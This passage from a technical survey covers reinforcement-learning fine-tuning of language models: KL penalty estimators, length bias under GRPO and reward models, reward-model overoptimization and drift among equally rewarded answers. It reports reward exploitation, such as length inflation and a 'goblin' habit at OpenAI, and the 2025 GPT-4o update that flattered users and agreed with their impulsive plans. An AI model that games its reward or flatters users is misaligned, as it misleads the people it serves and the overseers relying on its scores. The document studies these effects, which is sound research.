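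This stronger pull comes in rare, large steps. At p = 0.999, a sampled mistake has π_ref/π = 400, and such mistakes produce nearly all the pull. Large ratios could also explain why K3 caused severe gradient spikes in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studied language models that don't write strictly from left to right. Training there was steady with K2, half the square of ln(π/π_ref), which gives the correct gradient when the software differentiates it.

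In ordinary training, the choice matters more the further the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001 and found that K3 in the loss reached about the same reward for a given KL divergence as the correct gradient. The two divergences are nearly equal when the policies are close. When Tang and Munos instead used the penalty to make the 8B model imitate a 70B one, K3 in the loss made little progress.

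Shah and colleagues compared the two stable methods, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, at β = 0.05. With the Qwen model, K1 in the reward scored higher by a relative 6% on maths and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. With the Llama model, it scored higher by 16% on maths and 4% on the science subjects. *What Broke & Why* recommends putting the penalty in the reward, citing a large advantage outside the training subject, but only the Qwen model showed that advantage.

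Putting K1 in the reward also affects solved problems if GRPO normalizes the combined reward. When all eight answers in a group are right, each has a reward of 1 − β × K1. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation s cancels β, so even a tiny penalty produces advantages of ordinary size, which push the policy towards its reference. Shah and colleagues avoided this in their main experiments by subtracting a baseline without dividing by s.

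Another option is to keep the penalty in the loss but correct its gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes how the training library verl does this with k3+, which has the value of K3 but the gradient of K2. That gradient is correct on average when the current policy generated the answers, but biased when an older version of the policy did.

### Moving the reference

*Scaling Up RL* resets the reference to a recent copy of the policy so that the penalty doesn't stall a long run. In the two-answer model with the correct gradient, each reset lets the logit rise by another 1/β. After k complete rounds it has risen by k/β, as much as it would in a single run with a penalty of β/k.

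*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested whether lowering the penalty works as well as resetting the reference. It used β/i in round i and kept the original reference. This did better than a fixed β but worse than resets, although both methods have the same ideal policy in each round if the earlier rounds converged. The paper attributes the difference to resets keeping the policy close to answers that the reward model had scored reliably, while a weaker penalty lets the policy move further from them. A program that checks final answers is less likely to misjudge unfamiliar ones, so resets may have less of an advantage there.

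Resetting the reference model also discards the original proportions among right answers. If the ratio between two right answers has drifted from 3:1 to 1:9 by the time of the reset, the penalty then penalizes departures from 1:9.

Moving the reference only part of the way to the current model limits this climb. In *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024) penalize divergence from both the previous policy and the original model, with weights α and 1 − α. They show that this is equivalent to a single penalty towards a geometric mixture of the two. With two answers, the mixture takes a weighted average of the two models' logits, so over repeated rounds the total climb approaches 1/((1 − α)β). At α = 0.5 the limit is 2/β, while with full resets the climb has no limit. Alami and colleagues found that including the original model helped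 a 2-billion-parameter model on some tasks. But they trained it to prefer answers from an existing dataset to its own, so the result may not carry over to right-or-wrong rewards.

### Keeping the penalty or dropping it

Several recent recipes, including *DAPO*, use no KL penalty. Their developers argue that it is too conservative for models learning to write long chains of reasoning, because this training naturally moves them far from the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* explains that methods without such regularization rely on clipping, dynamic sampling and changes in how they normalize advantages to keep training stable. Dropping the penalty also avoids running the reference model on every answer.

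Shah and colleagues found that lower values of β gave higher accuracy on MATH with both stable methods, which supports a weak penalty in ordinary training. But they also trained models on answers generated by versions of the policy several updates old, as large systems often do to save time. Some of these runs were unstable without a penalty, and adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss stabilized them.

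*Scaling Up RL* found that the KL penalty was a stronger and more stable remedy for entropy collapse than *DAPO*'s techniques and temperature adjustment. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a penalty got worse during training when the only reward came at the end of an answer. However, that paper trained its models from scratch, and its penalty measured divergence from the policy that generated the current batch. Such a penalty limits each update but doesn't pull the policy back toward its starting point.

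*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes the collapse and the KL penalty only counteracts it, so developers must tune β carefully. The paper divides each outcome's reward by its probability. If two right outcomes each earn a reward of 1 and have probabilities of 90% and 10%, their rewards become about 1.1 and 10, which favours the rarer one. A KL penalty can then keep the policy close to its reference without also having to prevent collapse.

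Apart from the sail-problem ablation, none of these experiments varied the penalty on problems that the model had already solved. The calculations give little reason to keep the penalty if only accuracy on such problems matters, because it pulls towards a less accurate policy. Developers have more reason to keep it if they also want to preserve how the original model writes, because it is the only term in the usual loss that favours the original mix of right answers. It needs a β larger than 0.001 to do so reliably.

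## Length and style under continuous scores

A KL penalty still favors some right answers over others when a checker scores them all the same, and so does a reward model. A reward model's score is continuous, so two answers to the same prompt almost never tie, even when no reader would care which one they got.

Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to the bare answer "102" and 2.1 to a longer answer that also restates the question. If the policy writes the longer one with probability q, the average push towards it is 0.1 × q(1 − q). A checker would give both answers 1, so it would not push the policy towards either. Once the policy almost always writes the longer answer, a still longer one may score 2.2. Reward-model training also tends to inflate these gaps, so they can be larger than the preference data justify.

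The general rule resembles the covariance rule for entropy. If a training step raises each answer's log-probability by η times its advantage, the average length changes by

η × Cov(score, length).

The same holds for the number of lists, compliments or confident phrases. If the software first divides the scores by their standard deviation, the covariance becomes the correlation between score and length, multiplied by the standard deviation of the lengths, so the size of the score differences no longer matters. Answers keep growing as long as longer ones tend to score higher and the policy still writes answers of different lengths.

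### How much of the early gains came from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gain came from longer answers in 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained with PPO. They used three preference datasets: WebGPT (long answers to general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (dialogue). They grouped answers from before and after training by length, in 20-token bins, and calculated how much the reward had risen within each bin. The rest of the gain came from the shift to longer answers.

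| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate when training rewarded only length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The 2% figure is less certain than it looks, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the answers stayed shorter and the share was 15%. On Stack, the starting model already wrote close to the length limit, which probably explains part of the 53%.

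The length-only reward ignored content and peaked at a fixed target, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, yet it matched the learned reward model. The language models that judged the comparisons may favour length, but that can't fully explain the result. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, it won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Without the KL penalty, the length-only reward's win rate fell from 64% to 51% on RLCD and from 56% to 53% on WebGPT, so the penalty may have helped make the extra text useful, at least on RLCD.

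They trace the problem to the reward models. When they rebalanced the WebGPT pairs so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the reward's correlation with length disappeared. But the reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, so it had apparently learned mostly length. On RLCD, the same rebalancing left a correlation of 0.62.

### When the score rises and quality falls

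Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had earlier studied what happens when training pushes any imperfect score too far. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement and used it to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then trained policies against the smaller models. The large model's score first rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed

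R = d(α − β ln d), with d = √KL,

where KL is the divergence from the starting policy and α and β are fitted constants. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at ln d = α/β − 1, while the score is back to its starting value at ln d = α/β. At that point d is e ≈ 2.7 times its value at the peak.

The smaller reward model's score showed no such downturn and eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. Without a KL penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If both trends continued, a run whose true quality peaked at step 1,000 would return to its starting quality by about step 2,700, while its training score rose throughout.

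Larger reward models and more preference data delayed or softened the decline. A KL penalty didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the starting policy, so Gao and colleagues compare it to early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never established how the constants depend on the amount of preference data.

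The same curve fits DPO, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Length is therefore only one of the features training can exploit.

### Newer models still write longer answers

Better reward models haven't removed the effect. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 models, with thinking mode off, for 400 steps against Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 reward model. They compared GRPO with their own method, GR³, which multiplies each reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer.

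| Model | Training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

GRPO at least doubled the length of the answers. The smaller model gained 19 points on Arena-Hard but lost six on AlpacaEval, possibly because AlpacaEval corrects its scores for length and Arena-Hard, as used here, doesn't. In the GR³ rows, the models reach the same Arena-Hard scores with answers about half as long.

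Li and colleagues bounded the reward in these runs by subtracting the score of a reference answer and passing the difference through a sigmoid, so no answer could earn more than 1. Answers still grew longer, probably in large part because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

### How a tie-breaker takes over

Take four right answers with a small length penalty. Their rewards are 1, 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997. The mean is 0.9985 and the standard deviation is 0.00112, so the advantages are

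+1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

Penalties of 0, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 would produce the same advantages as penalties of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The software adds a constant, often around a millionth, to the standard deviation, but this limits the magnification only when the penalties are about that small.

If a wrong answer replaces the longest one, the rewards are 1, 0.999, 0.998 and 0, and the advantages are +0.580, +0.577, +0.575 and −1.73. The advantages of neighbouring right answers now differ by 0.002, compared with 0.89 before. A single mistake therefore weakens the tie-breaker nearly 400-fold, but the tie-breaker returns to full strength in most groups as mistakes become rare.

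The magnified penalty can even reduce accuracy. Suppose the policy chooses between a long style that is always right and a short style that sometimes fails, at a rate training can't change. Right answers in the long style lose 0.001. The table shows the average push towards the short style, for groups of eight and a policy that uses each style half the time.

| Failure rate of the short style | GRPO with division by s | Without the division |
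|---|---|---|
| 0% | +0.46 | +0.0002 |
| 10% | +0.25 | −0.022 |
| 25% | +0.02 | −0.054 |
| 30% | −0.04 | −0.065 |

Without the division, training favors the short style only if that style fails less than once in a thousand attempts, which is the trade-off the reward specifies. Adding the division makes training favor a style that fails 10% of the time until, in this model, the policy uses nothing else. Two thirds of the groups contain no mistake at first, and in those groups the 0.001 penalty affects the policy as strongly as a right-or-wrong reward would.

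This may have happened when Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on maths with an existing method that penalizes length only in correct answers. On MATH500, where most answers are correct, plain GRPO reached 87.2% with 5,788 tokens per answer. A penalty coefficient of 0.01 gave 76.0% with 1,349 tokens, and a coefficient of 0.2 gave 60.5% with 1,265. On the much harder AIME 2024, neither penalty lowered accuracy. The twentyfold difference in the coefficient hardly changed the length of answers to the easy problems, as the calculation predicts. But the method also divides by the spread of lengths in each group when it measures an answer's length, and that spread becomes very small on easy problems. Li and colleagues blame this second division, but their experiment can't separate its effect from that of the first.

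*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two answers per group, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the reward difference. The division affects right-or-wrong rewards much less. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the relative weight of groups by a factor of at most 1.51.

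*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) contrasts this with a recommender whose reward is the share of people who named an item. If 40 people responded, an item named by one can earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run with such rewards diverged after about 850 steps. Another run, with a different model and a length control, trained normally, so the paper treats this magnification as a worst case.

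### A different length bias in GRPO

GRPO has another length bias, which occurs even without a length penalty or a reward model. The usual software averages the loss over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. In a group with seven right answers and one wrong one, each right answer has an advantage of 0.38, which is 0.0038 per token if the answer has 100 tokens and 0.0009 if it has 400. The wrong answer has an advantage of −2.65, which is −0.026 per token over 100 tokens but only −0.0026 over 1,000.

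Training therefore encourages short right answers most and discourages long wrong answers least. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that, as a result, training only on right answers should make answers shorter and training only on wrong ones should make them longer.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and found the same averaging in five popular implementations of PPO. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides every answer's loss by the same constant and drops the division by the standard deviation. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with each method, GRPO's answers kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off. Dr. GRPO largely stopped this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems. Because Dr. GRPO makes both changes together, the comparison doesn't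 show how much each contributes.

With a right-or-wrong reward, this bias can't affect a group whose answers are all right, because their advantages are all zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) makes the same point by equating the size of the GRPO update with the group's standard deviation, which is zero here. Adding a length penalty or a reward-model score makes the advantages nonzero again, so the bias affects these groups too.

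### Answers that shrink after scores stop improving

Responses can also get shorter without a length penalty. In an informal report with public code, Wu (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 12,000 MATH problems for 93 steps, with a reward of 1 for a correct boxed answer and 0 otherwise. Accuracy stopped improving before step 30 with all three training algorithms Wu tried, but the text after the model's final answer kept getting shorter. Most of this extra text came from a few extremely long responses, often containing code, which became rarer.

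This is a plateau rather than reward saturation, since the model still failed many problems and groups with both correct and incorrect answers still supplied a gradient. Text after the answer can lower the score by using up the 1,500-token limit before the model boxes an answer, or by including a second, wrong answer that causes the checker to misgrade the response. Either effect would leave a small incentive to cut that text. Alternatively, falling entropy may have made the model more and more likely to stop right after the box, which was already its usual ending.

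The report doesn't test these explanations, and it covers only short runs on one small model. It also seems to conflict with the GRPO run by Liu and colleagues, in which answers kept growing as the reward levelled off. The two projects average the loss differently. Wu averages over all tokens in a small batch, which gives every token the same weight, so long wrong answers don't get a smaller penalty per token. A stronger study would train the same model with each averaging method for thousands of steps and track the text after the answer separately from the reasoning before it.

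### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

Commercial models learn from many reward signals at once, and a small signal can give a model a visible habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more often. The increase became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

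ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, that is about 78 times the rate of the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher. The reward could therefore favor one of two otherwise equally good answers because it mentioned a creature. Although the reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, creature mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions.

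Developers had also reused some of the model's own answers as examples for supervised training, and GPT-5.5's examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Later models could therefore learn the habit from these examples, even without the original reward.

A simple calculation suggests why such a habit can escape notice at first. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that in a simplified policy, where raising one answer's logit doesn't change the others, an answer's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. If a rare phrase has probability p and a constant score advantage, 1/p falls at a nearly constant rate. Going from one answer in 1,000 to one in 100 lowers 1/p by 900, while going from one in 100 to one in ten lowers it by only 90, so the second tenfold increase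 takes about a tenth as long.

Shang and colleagues prove that reward errors hardly affect training if they fall on answers that are improbable enough at the start. But their guarantee covers a fixed amount of training, and the threshold for "improbable enough" falls exponentially as training gets longer.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress the habit. The audit gives good evidence that the reward contributed to the habit, but it doesn't include a training run with only that reward removed. OpenAI also doesn't report whether the other rewards had levelled off.

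Flattery spread in a similar way a year earlier, with more serious effects. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model agree with users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. OpenAI released the update after good results in tests on a small group of users, even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

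### What the remedies leave unbounded

A sigmoid limits how high a reward can go, but it doesn't create ties, and GRPO largely undoes the flattening when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers beat the reference answer by 5, 6, 7 and 8 points of raw score.

| Raw lead over the reference | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward after the sigmoid | 0.9933 | 0.9975 | 0.9991 | 0.9997 |
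| Advantage from the raw scores | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| Advantage from the sigmoid rewards | −1.64 | +0.05 | +0.68 | +0.91 |

The rewards differ by less than 0.7%, yet the advantages are as large as before. If the longest answer has the highest score, it is still reinforced most strongly. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the sigmoid would work as intended, because one more raw point adds about 0.004 to the reward at a lead of 5 but 0.0006 at a lead of 7.

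A per-token penalty directly pushes answers to be shorter but sets no lower limit on length, and a very short wrong answer incurs almost no penalty. Li and colleagues found that every such penalty they tried shortened answers quickly and damaged task performance. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to PPO, the reward did not rise on two of their three datasets. Tripling the KL coefficient nearly halved the length of WebGPT answers, from 230 tokens to 120, but those answers won only 45% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

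A length threshold has no effect on answers below the limit, so they can still grow up to it. The limit is also the same for easy and hard problems. In Li and colleagues' tests on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a limit of 4,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than a point on MATH500 but from 41.0% to 32.5% on AIME 2024. They also tried penalizing length only when an answer's reward-model score passed a threshold. Every threshold gave a lower task reward than plain GRPO, and the answers became shorter than the original model's.

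GR³ had the best results of the methods in that study. It multiplies the reward by 1/(1 + α × length/average length), so a wrong answer with zero reward gains nothing by being short. For chat, α was only 0.00133. An answer twice as long as the group's average gets about 0.13% less reward than it would at average length.

Such a tiny penalty can matter because of the sigmoid. When an answer is only as good as the reference, gaining 0.003 points of raw score offsets doubling its length. At a lead of 5 points, offsetting it takes 0.22 points. Above a lead of about 6.6 points, no gain is enough, because the sigmoid can rise by less than 0.13%. This fits the length curve under GR³, which rose early in training and then fell. GR³ also drops groups in which every answer earns the maximum reward, since length alone would decide their advantages. But it controls only length, so the reward model's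 bias toward lists, praise or goblins remains.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation keeps a tie-breaker in proportion to its coefficient, but it doesn't correct a reward model that gives longer answers higher scores. Leaving it out may do little harm to performance. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tried Dr. GRPO on grade-school maths with a one-billion-parameter model, and two runs reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO. However, those runs lasted only 80 steps and ended far from the ceiling, and the division matters most near the ceiling. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* instead divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which avoids magnifying a tiny difference within one nearly unanimous group. On its two-billion-parameter model, though, dividing within each group gave better results.

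## Drift among solutions that earn the same reward

A length penalty or a reward-model score changes a model's style by breaking ties between right answers. A model can also change without a tiebreaker, because many answers to a problem earn the same reward and many settings of the weights produce the same answers. Random sampling, noisy gradients and the optimizer can all move a model between these answers or settings. This section calls a change drift if the training signal neither favours nor resists it, and selection if the signal favours it, even weakly.

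### Two right answers and no baseline

Suppose the policy answers 17 × 6 with either "102" or "The answer is 102", and both earn a reward of 1. Each answer has its own logit, z is the gap between the two logits, and p is the probability of the short answer. Without a baseline, every sampled answer gets a weight of 1, so training makes whichever answer it happens to sample more likely. With a learning rate of η, the gap changes by

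+2η(1 − p) with probability p, and −2ηp with probability 1 − p.

The two cases cancel on average, since p × 2η(1 − p) equals (1 − p) × 2ηp. But the variance of the change is

p × 4η²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × 4η²p² = 4η²p(1 − p),

so the gap wanders. The table follows four samples with η = 1, which is far too large for real training but makes the movement visible.

| Sampled answer | Change in z | New z | Probability of the short answer |
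|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 50% |
| short | +1.00 | 1.00 | 73% |
| short | +0.54 | 1.54 | 82% |
| short | +0.35 | 1.89 | 87% |
| long | −1.74 | 0.15 | 54% |

The variance is 1 at p = 0.5 but only 0.004 at p = 0.999. The gap therefore moves slowly once the policy strongly favors one answer, and the policy spends most of its time in that state, though it doesn't stay there forever. If the policy keeps producing the short answer, the probability of the long one falls only as 1/(2t) after t samples, so the chance that the long answer never appears between samples 100 and 10,000 is about 10%. A smaller learning rate slows everything down. At η = 0.01, the gap takes around 10,000 samples to drift a distance of 1.

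GRPO's baseline stops this drift when all the rewards are equal, because every advantage is zero, whatever the mix of short and long answers. PPO's learned baseline only weakens the drift. If that baseline leaves each answer with an advantage of 0.01, the policy takes 10,000 times as many samples to drift as far as it would with an advantage of 1.

The cancellation ends as soon as a group contains a mistake. With one wrong answer in a group of eight, the seven right answers all get the same positive advantage. If the policy gives the short answer 70% of the time, about five of the seven are short, so the short answer gains more. This push consistently favors the short answer, so it is selection, even though both answers earn the same reward. If each answer has its own logit, the short answer's share rises from 70% to about 83% while the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. Plyusov and colleagues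 attribute the loss of rarer correct solutions to the same kind of effect. At an even split, the push favors neither answer, so one gets ahead by chance and selection then widens its lead.

### Baselines and premature commitment

Chance can even make a policy settle on a worse answer. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave a policy two actions with rewards of 1 and 0 and set the baseline at −1, so that sampling either action made it more likely. They used the natural policy gradient, which here divides each push by the probability of the sampled action. In 100 runs of 200 steps, the policy got stuck on the worse action 5%, 14% or 22% of the time, more often at larger learning rates.

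Noise in the gradient doesn't fully explain this. The baseline also changes how a policy explores: a low one makes it repeat the action it just took, and a high one makes it try another. Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that gave the gradient the same variance, on a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline ended on the second-best action, while all of those with the higher baseline found the best.

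*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) measures a policy's tendency to commit to one action by calculating how fast the probability of all other actions would fall if the policy sampled the same action forever. If that probability falls no faster than 1/t, the policy will eventually try something else, but if it falls faster than that by some power of t, the policy may never do so. The probability falls right at the 1/t limit under the ordinary policy gradient and exponentially fast under the natural policy gradient.

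Their convergence results assume a single best action, but the commitment calculation also works when actions tie. If the two equally good answers above start at even odds and η = 1, the natural gradient has an 82% chance of never sampling any answer but the first one it tried, compared with zero for the ordinary policy gradient.

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that subtracting the policy's expected reward slows the natural gradient to the 1/t limit as well. The policy can still take very long to leave a suboptimal action. In one simulation with noisy rewards, a policy started with 88% of its probability on an action worth 0.95 and needed about eight million updates to move to one worth 0.97.

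### How noise moves weights after the loss reaches zero

Different weights can also produce the same answers. Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, u × v, and its training label is 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) both fit perfectly, as does every other point on the curve uv = 1. The gradient is zero all along this curve, so gradient descent stops at the first point it reaches.

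Now add a random error to the label at every step, which researchers call label noise. Let e be the noisy label minus the output. Gradient descent on the loss ½e² adds ηev to u and ηeu to v, which turns the difference u² − v² into

(u² − v²)(1 − η²e²).

The difference between the squares shrinks whether e is positive or negative, so the weights move steadily from (2, 0.5) towards (1, 1) even though the errors average to zero. With η = 0.01 and errors of ±0.5, the difference halves about every 28,000 steps, whereas fitting the label takes about a hundred steps. Dividing the learning rate by ten makes the halving take a hundred times as long.

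The point (1, 1) is also the flattest on the curve, so small changes to the weights raise the loss least there. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved a general version for networks trained with squared error in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. Among the weights that fit the data, label noise pushes the network toward those where its output is least sensitive to small weight changes, measured by the squared length of the output's gradient. In the example, this measure is u² + v², which is 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and 2 at (1, 1).

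They also trained small networks to draw a curve through a set of points. Without label noise, training stopped at a curve about 5.2 long. With noise, the network first fitted the points and then, much more slowly, shortened the curve to about 4.3.

The movement has a direction because the noise pushes the weights off the set of perfect solutions, and the gradient that brings them back also moves them slightly along that set. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes this motion for any kind of gradient noise. Its speed is proportional to the square of the learning rate η, so it matters only after about 1/η² steps. The motion can greatly reduce the number of training examples needed. In a regression model where only κ of d inputs matter, training with label noise needs on the order of κ ln d examples, while ordinary gradient descent from large starting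 weights needs at least on the order of d. With 10 relevant inputs out of 10,000, that is about 92 examples versus 10,000, ignoring constants.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, tested the effect on ResNet18, a convolutional image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. They started from two sets of weights that had 100% training accuracy but generalized poorly. One came from gradient descent on the whole dataset at once and had 76% test accuracy. The other came from training the network to memorize random labels and then training it on the true ones, and had 48% test accuracy.

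Training then continued with 20% of the labels randomly flipped at each step. From the first starting point, the network reached the test accuracy of ordinary training from scratch, and from the second it came within a percentage point. Test accuracy closely tracked flatness as both increased. In theory, momentum of 0.9 makes the effect ten times as strong, and the runs with momentum did better.

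This is good evidence that a network can change a great deal after it has fitted its training data. Flatness may not have caused the whole improvement, though, because flipping labels also gives the margin a finite target, just as disagreement between raters does for a reward model.

Damian and colleagues point out that without label noise, ordinary stochastic gradient descent stays at such solutions, because both the gradient and its noise vanish once every example has zero loss. (Under cross-entropy they become tiny but never vanish.) In GRPO, the gradient and its noise also vanish when every answer in every group is right.

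An unreliable checker would supply the missing noise. If it wrongly rejected 1% of right answers at random, 7.7% of all-correct groups of eight would contain a reward of zero, and each of those groups would push the weights in an arbitrary direction. No one knows whether this would move a language model towards flatter or simpler solutions. Damian and colleagues also construct a case in which ordinary minibatch noise drives the weights in an endless cycle, so noise doesn't necessarily improve the solution.

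### Representations that change while performance doesn't

Neuroscientists have found that, over days, individual neurons in a mouse's brain change what they respond to, even while the mouse performs a familiar task equally well. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) defines representational drift as a change in how a network represents a task without a change in performance. It also happens in artificial networks, where researchers can examine every weight.

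In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) trained a small network to predict what a simulated animal would see next as it moved along a corridor. The network learned the task quickly, but they kept training it with random noise added to the weights. The loss stayed flat while more and more units became inactive, and the remaining units became more closely tied to particular positions in the corridor.

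They divide training into three overlapping phases. First the network learns the task. Then its general properties, such as the share of active units, move slowly in one direction. Finally these properties settle, but individual units keep changing their roles at random. Nearly all of their 1,151 simulations, which varied the task, the learning rule and the noise, had a fast phase of learning followed by much slower movement at low loss.

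Without added noise, plain gradient descent stopped changing the network once it had learned the task, but Adam and a related optimizer, RMSprop, kept silencing units. Ratzon and colleagues suggest that dividing by recent gradient sizes, as both of these do, acts as a source of noise when the gradients are close to zero.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, calculated the drift exactly for a two-layer linear network. Noise pushes the weights only a limited distance away from the set of best solutions, but they diffuse freely along it. The more often training presents an input, the more slowly its representation drifts. If language models behave the same way, their rarely practised skills would drift fastest, but such a simple network is weak evidence for that.

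Other sources of randomness can also cause drift. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* found that dropout, which switches off random units during training, made image networks drift in a way that resembled the drift recorded in the visual cortex of mice.

When part of a network drifts, performance holds only if the rest of the network compensates. In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, the output weights continually realigned as the hidden layer changed. When the researchers froze the output weights and let the hidden layer drift without a learning signal, performance got much worse. By contrast, *Stability through plasticity* confines its simulated drift to directions that don't affect the output, so performance stays perfect by construction.

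A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a network's activations. Like a frozen output layer, a trained probe stays fixed while the network changes, so a probe trained on an early checkpoint could fail on a later one even if the model's answers were the same.

### Adam and weight decay when gradients vanish

Adam's momentum carries a model only a short way after the gradients stop. With the usual constants, the running average of the gradient shrinks by 10% per step, while its divisor barely changes. The remaining steps therefore add up to about nine times the last one (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + …). At a learning rate of one millionth, a weight would move about nine millionths in total.

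A rare gradient after a long silence can have a larger effect. Suppose both running averages have decayed to almost nothing when a gradient g arrives. Then m = 0.1g and v = 0.001g², and the step is

0.1/√0.001 ≈ 3.2 learning rates,

whatever the size of g, as long as it is well above the constant ε. Momentum adds about nine further steps' worth, which brings the total to about 32 learning rates from one gradient.

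But the silence must be very long, because v loses only 0.1% per step. After 1,000 silent steps, a gradient of the usual size at first moves the weight by only 0.17 learning rates. The full effect takes about 10,000 silent steps. The sail-problem run probably had about one failure per step late in training, so the model as a whole was never silent for nearly that long. Individual weights might have been, such as those for a token that is rare in the training data.

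Weight decay does even less. At the sail-problem run's settings, it would need 69 million updates to halve the weights. Each update would shrink them by one part in a hundred million, which is too small a change for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to register, so rounding should cancel the shrinkage every time. This would explain why weight decay made no detectable difference to the sail-problem scores.

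The gradients themselves matter much more, and a steady gradient moves a weight much further than a random one. With Adam and the same learning rate, a gradient that always points the same way moves a weight of 0.02 by about 10% in 2,000 updates. If the gradient's sign is random, the weight moves only about 0.2%, because the distance grows as the square root of the number of updates. So over a long run, even weak selection can easily move weights further than drift does.

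### Language models that stop boxing their answers

The clearest measurements of this drift in language models concern a formatting habit. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares a lenient checker, which gives a right answer the same reward with or without a LaTeX box, and a strict one, which requires the box. The paper counts a model as having drifted when its lenient accuracy exceeds its strict accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

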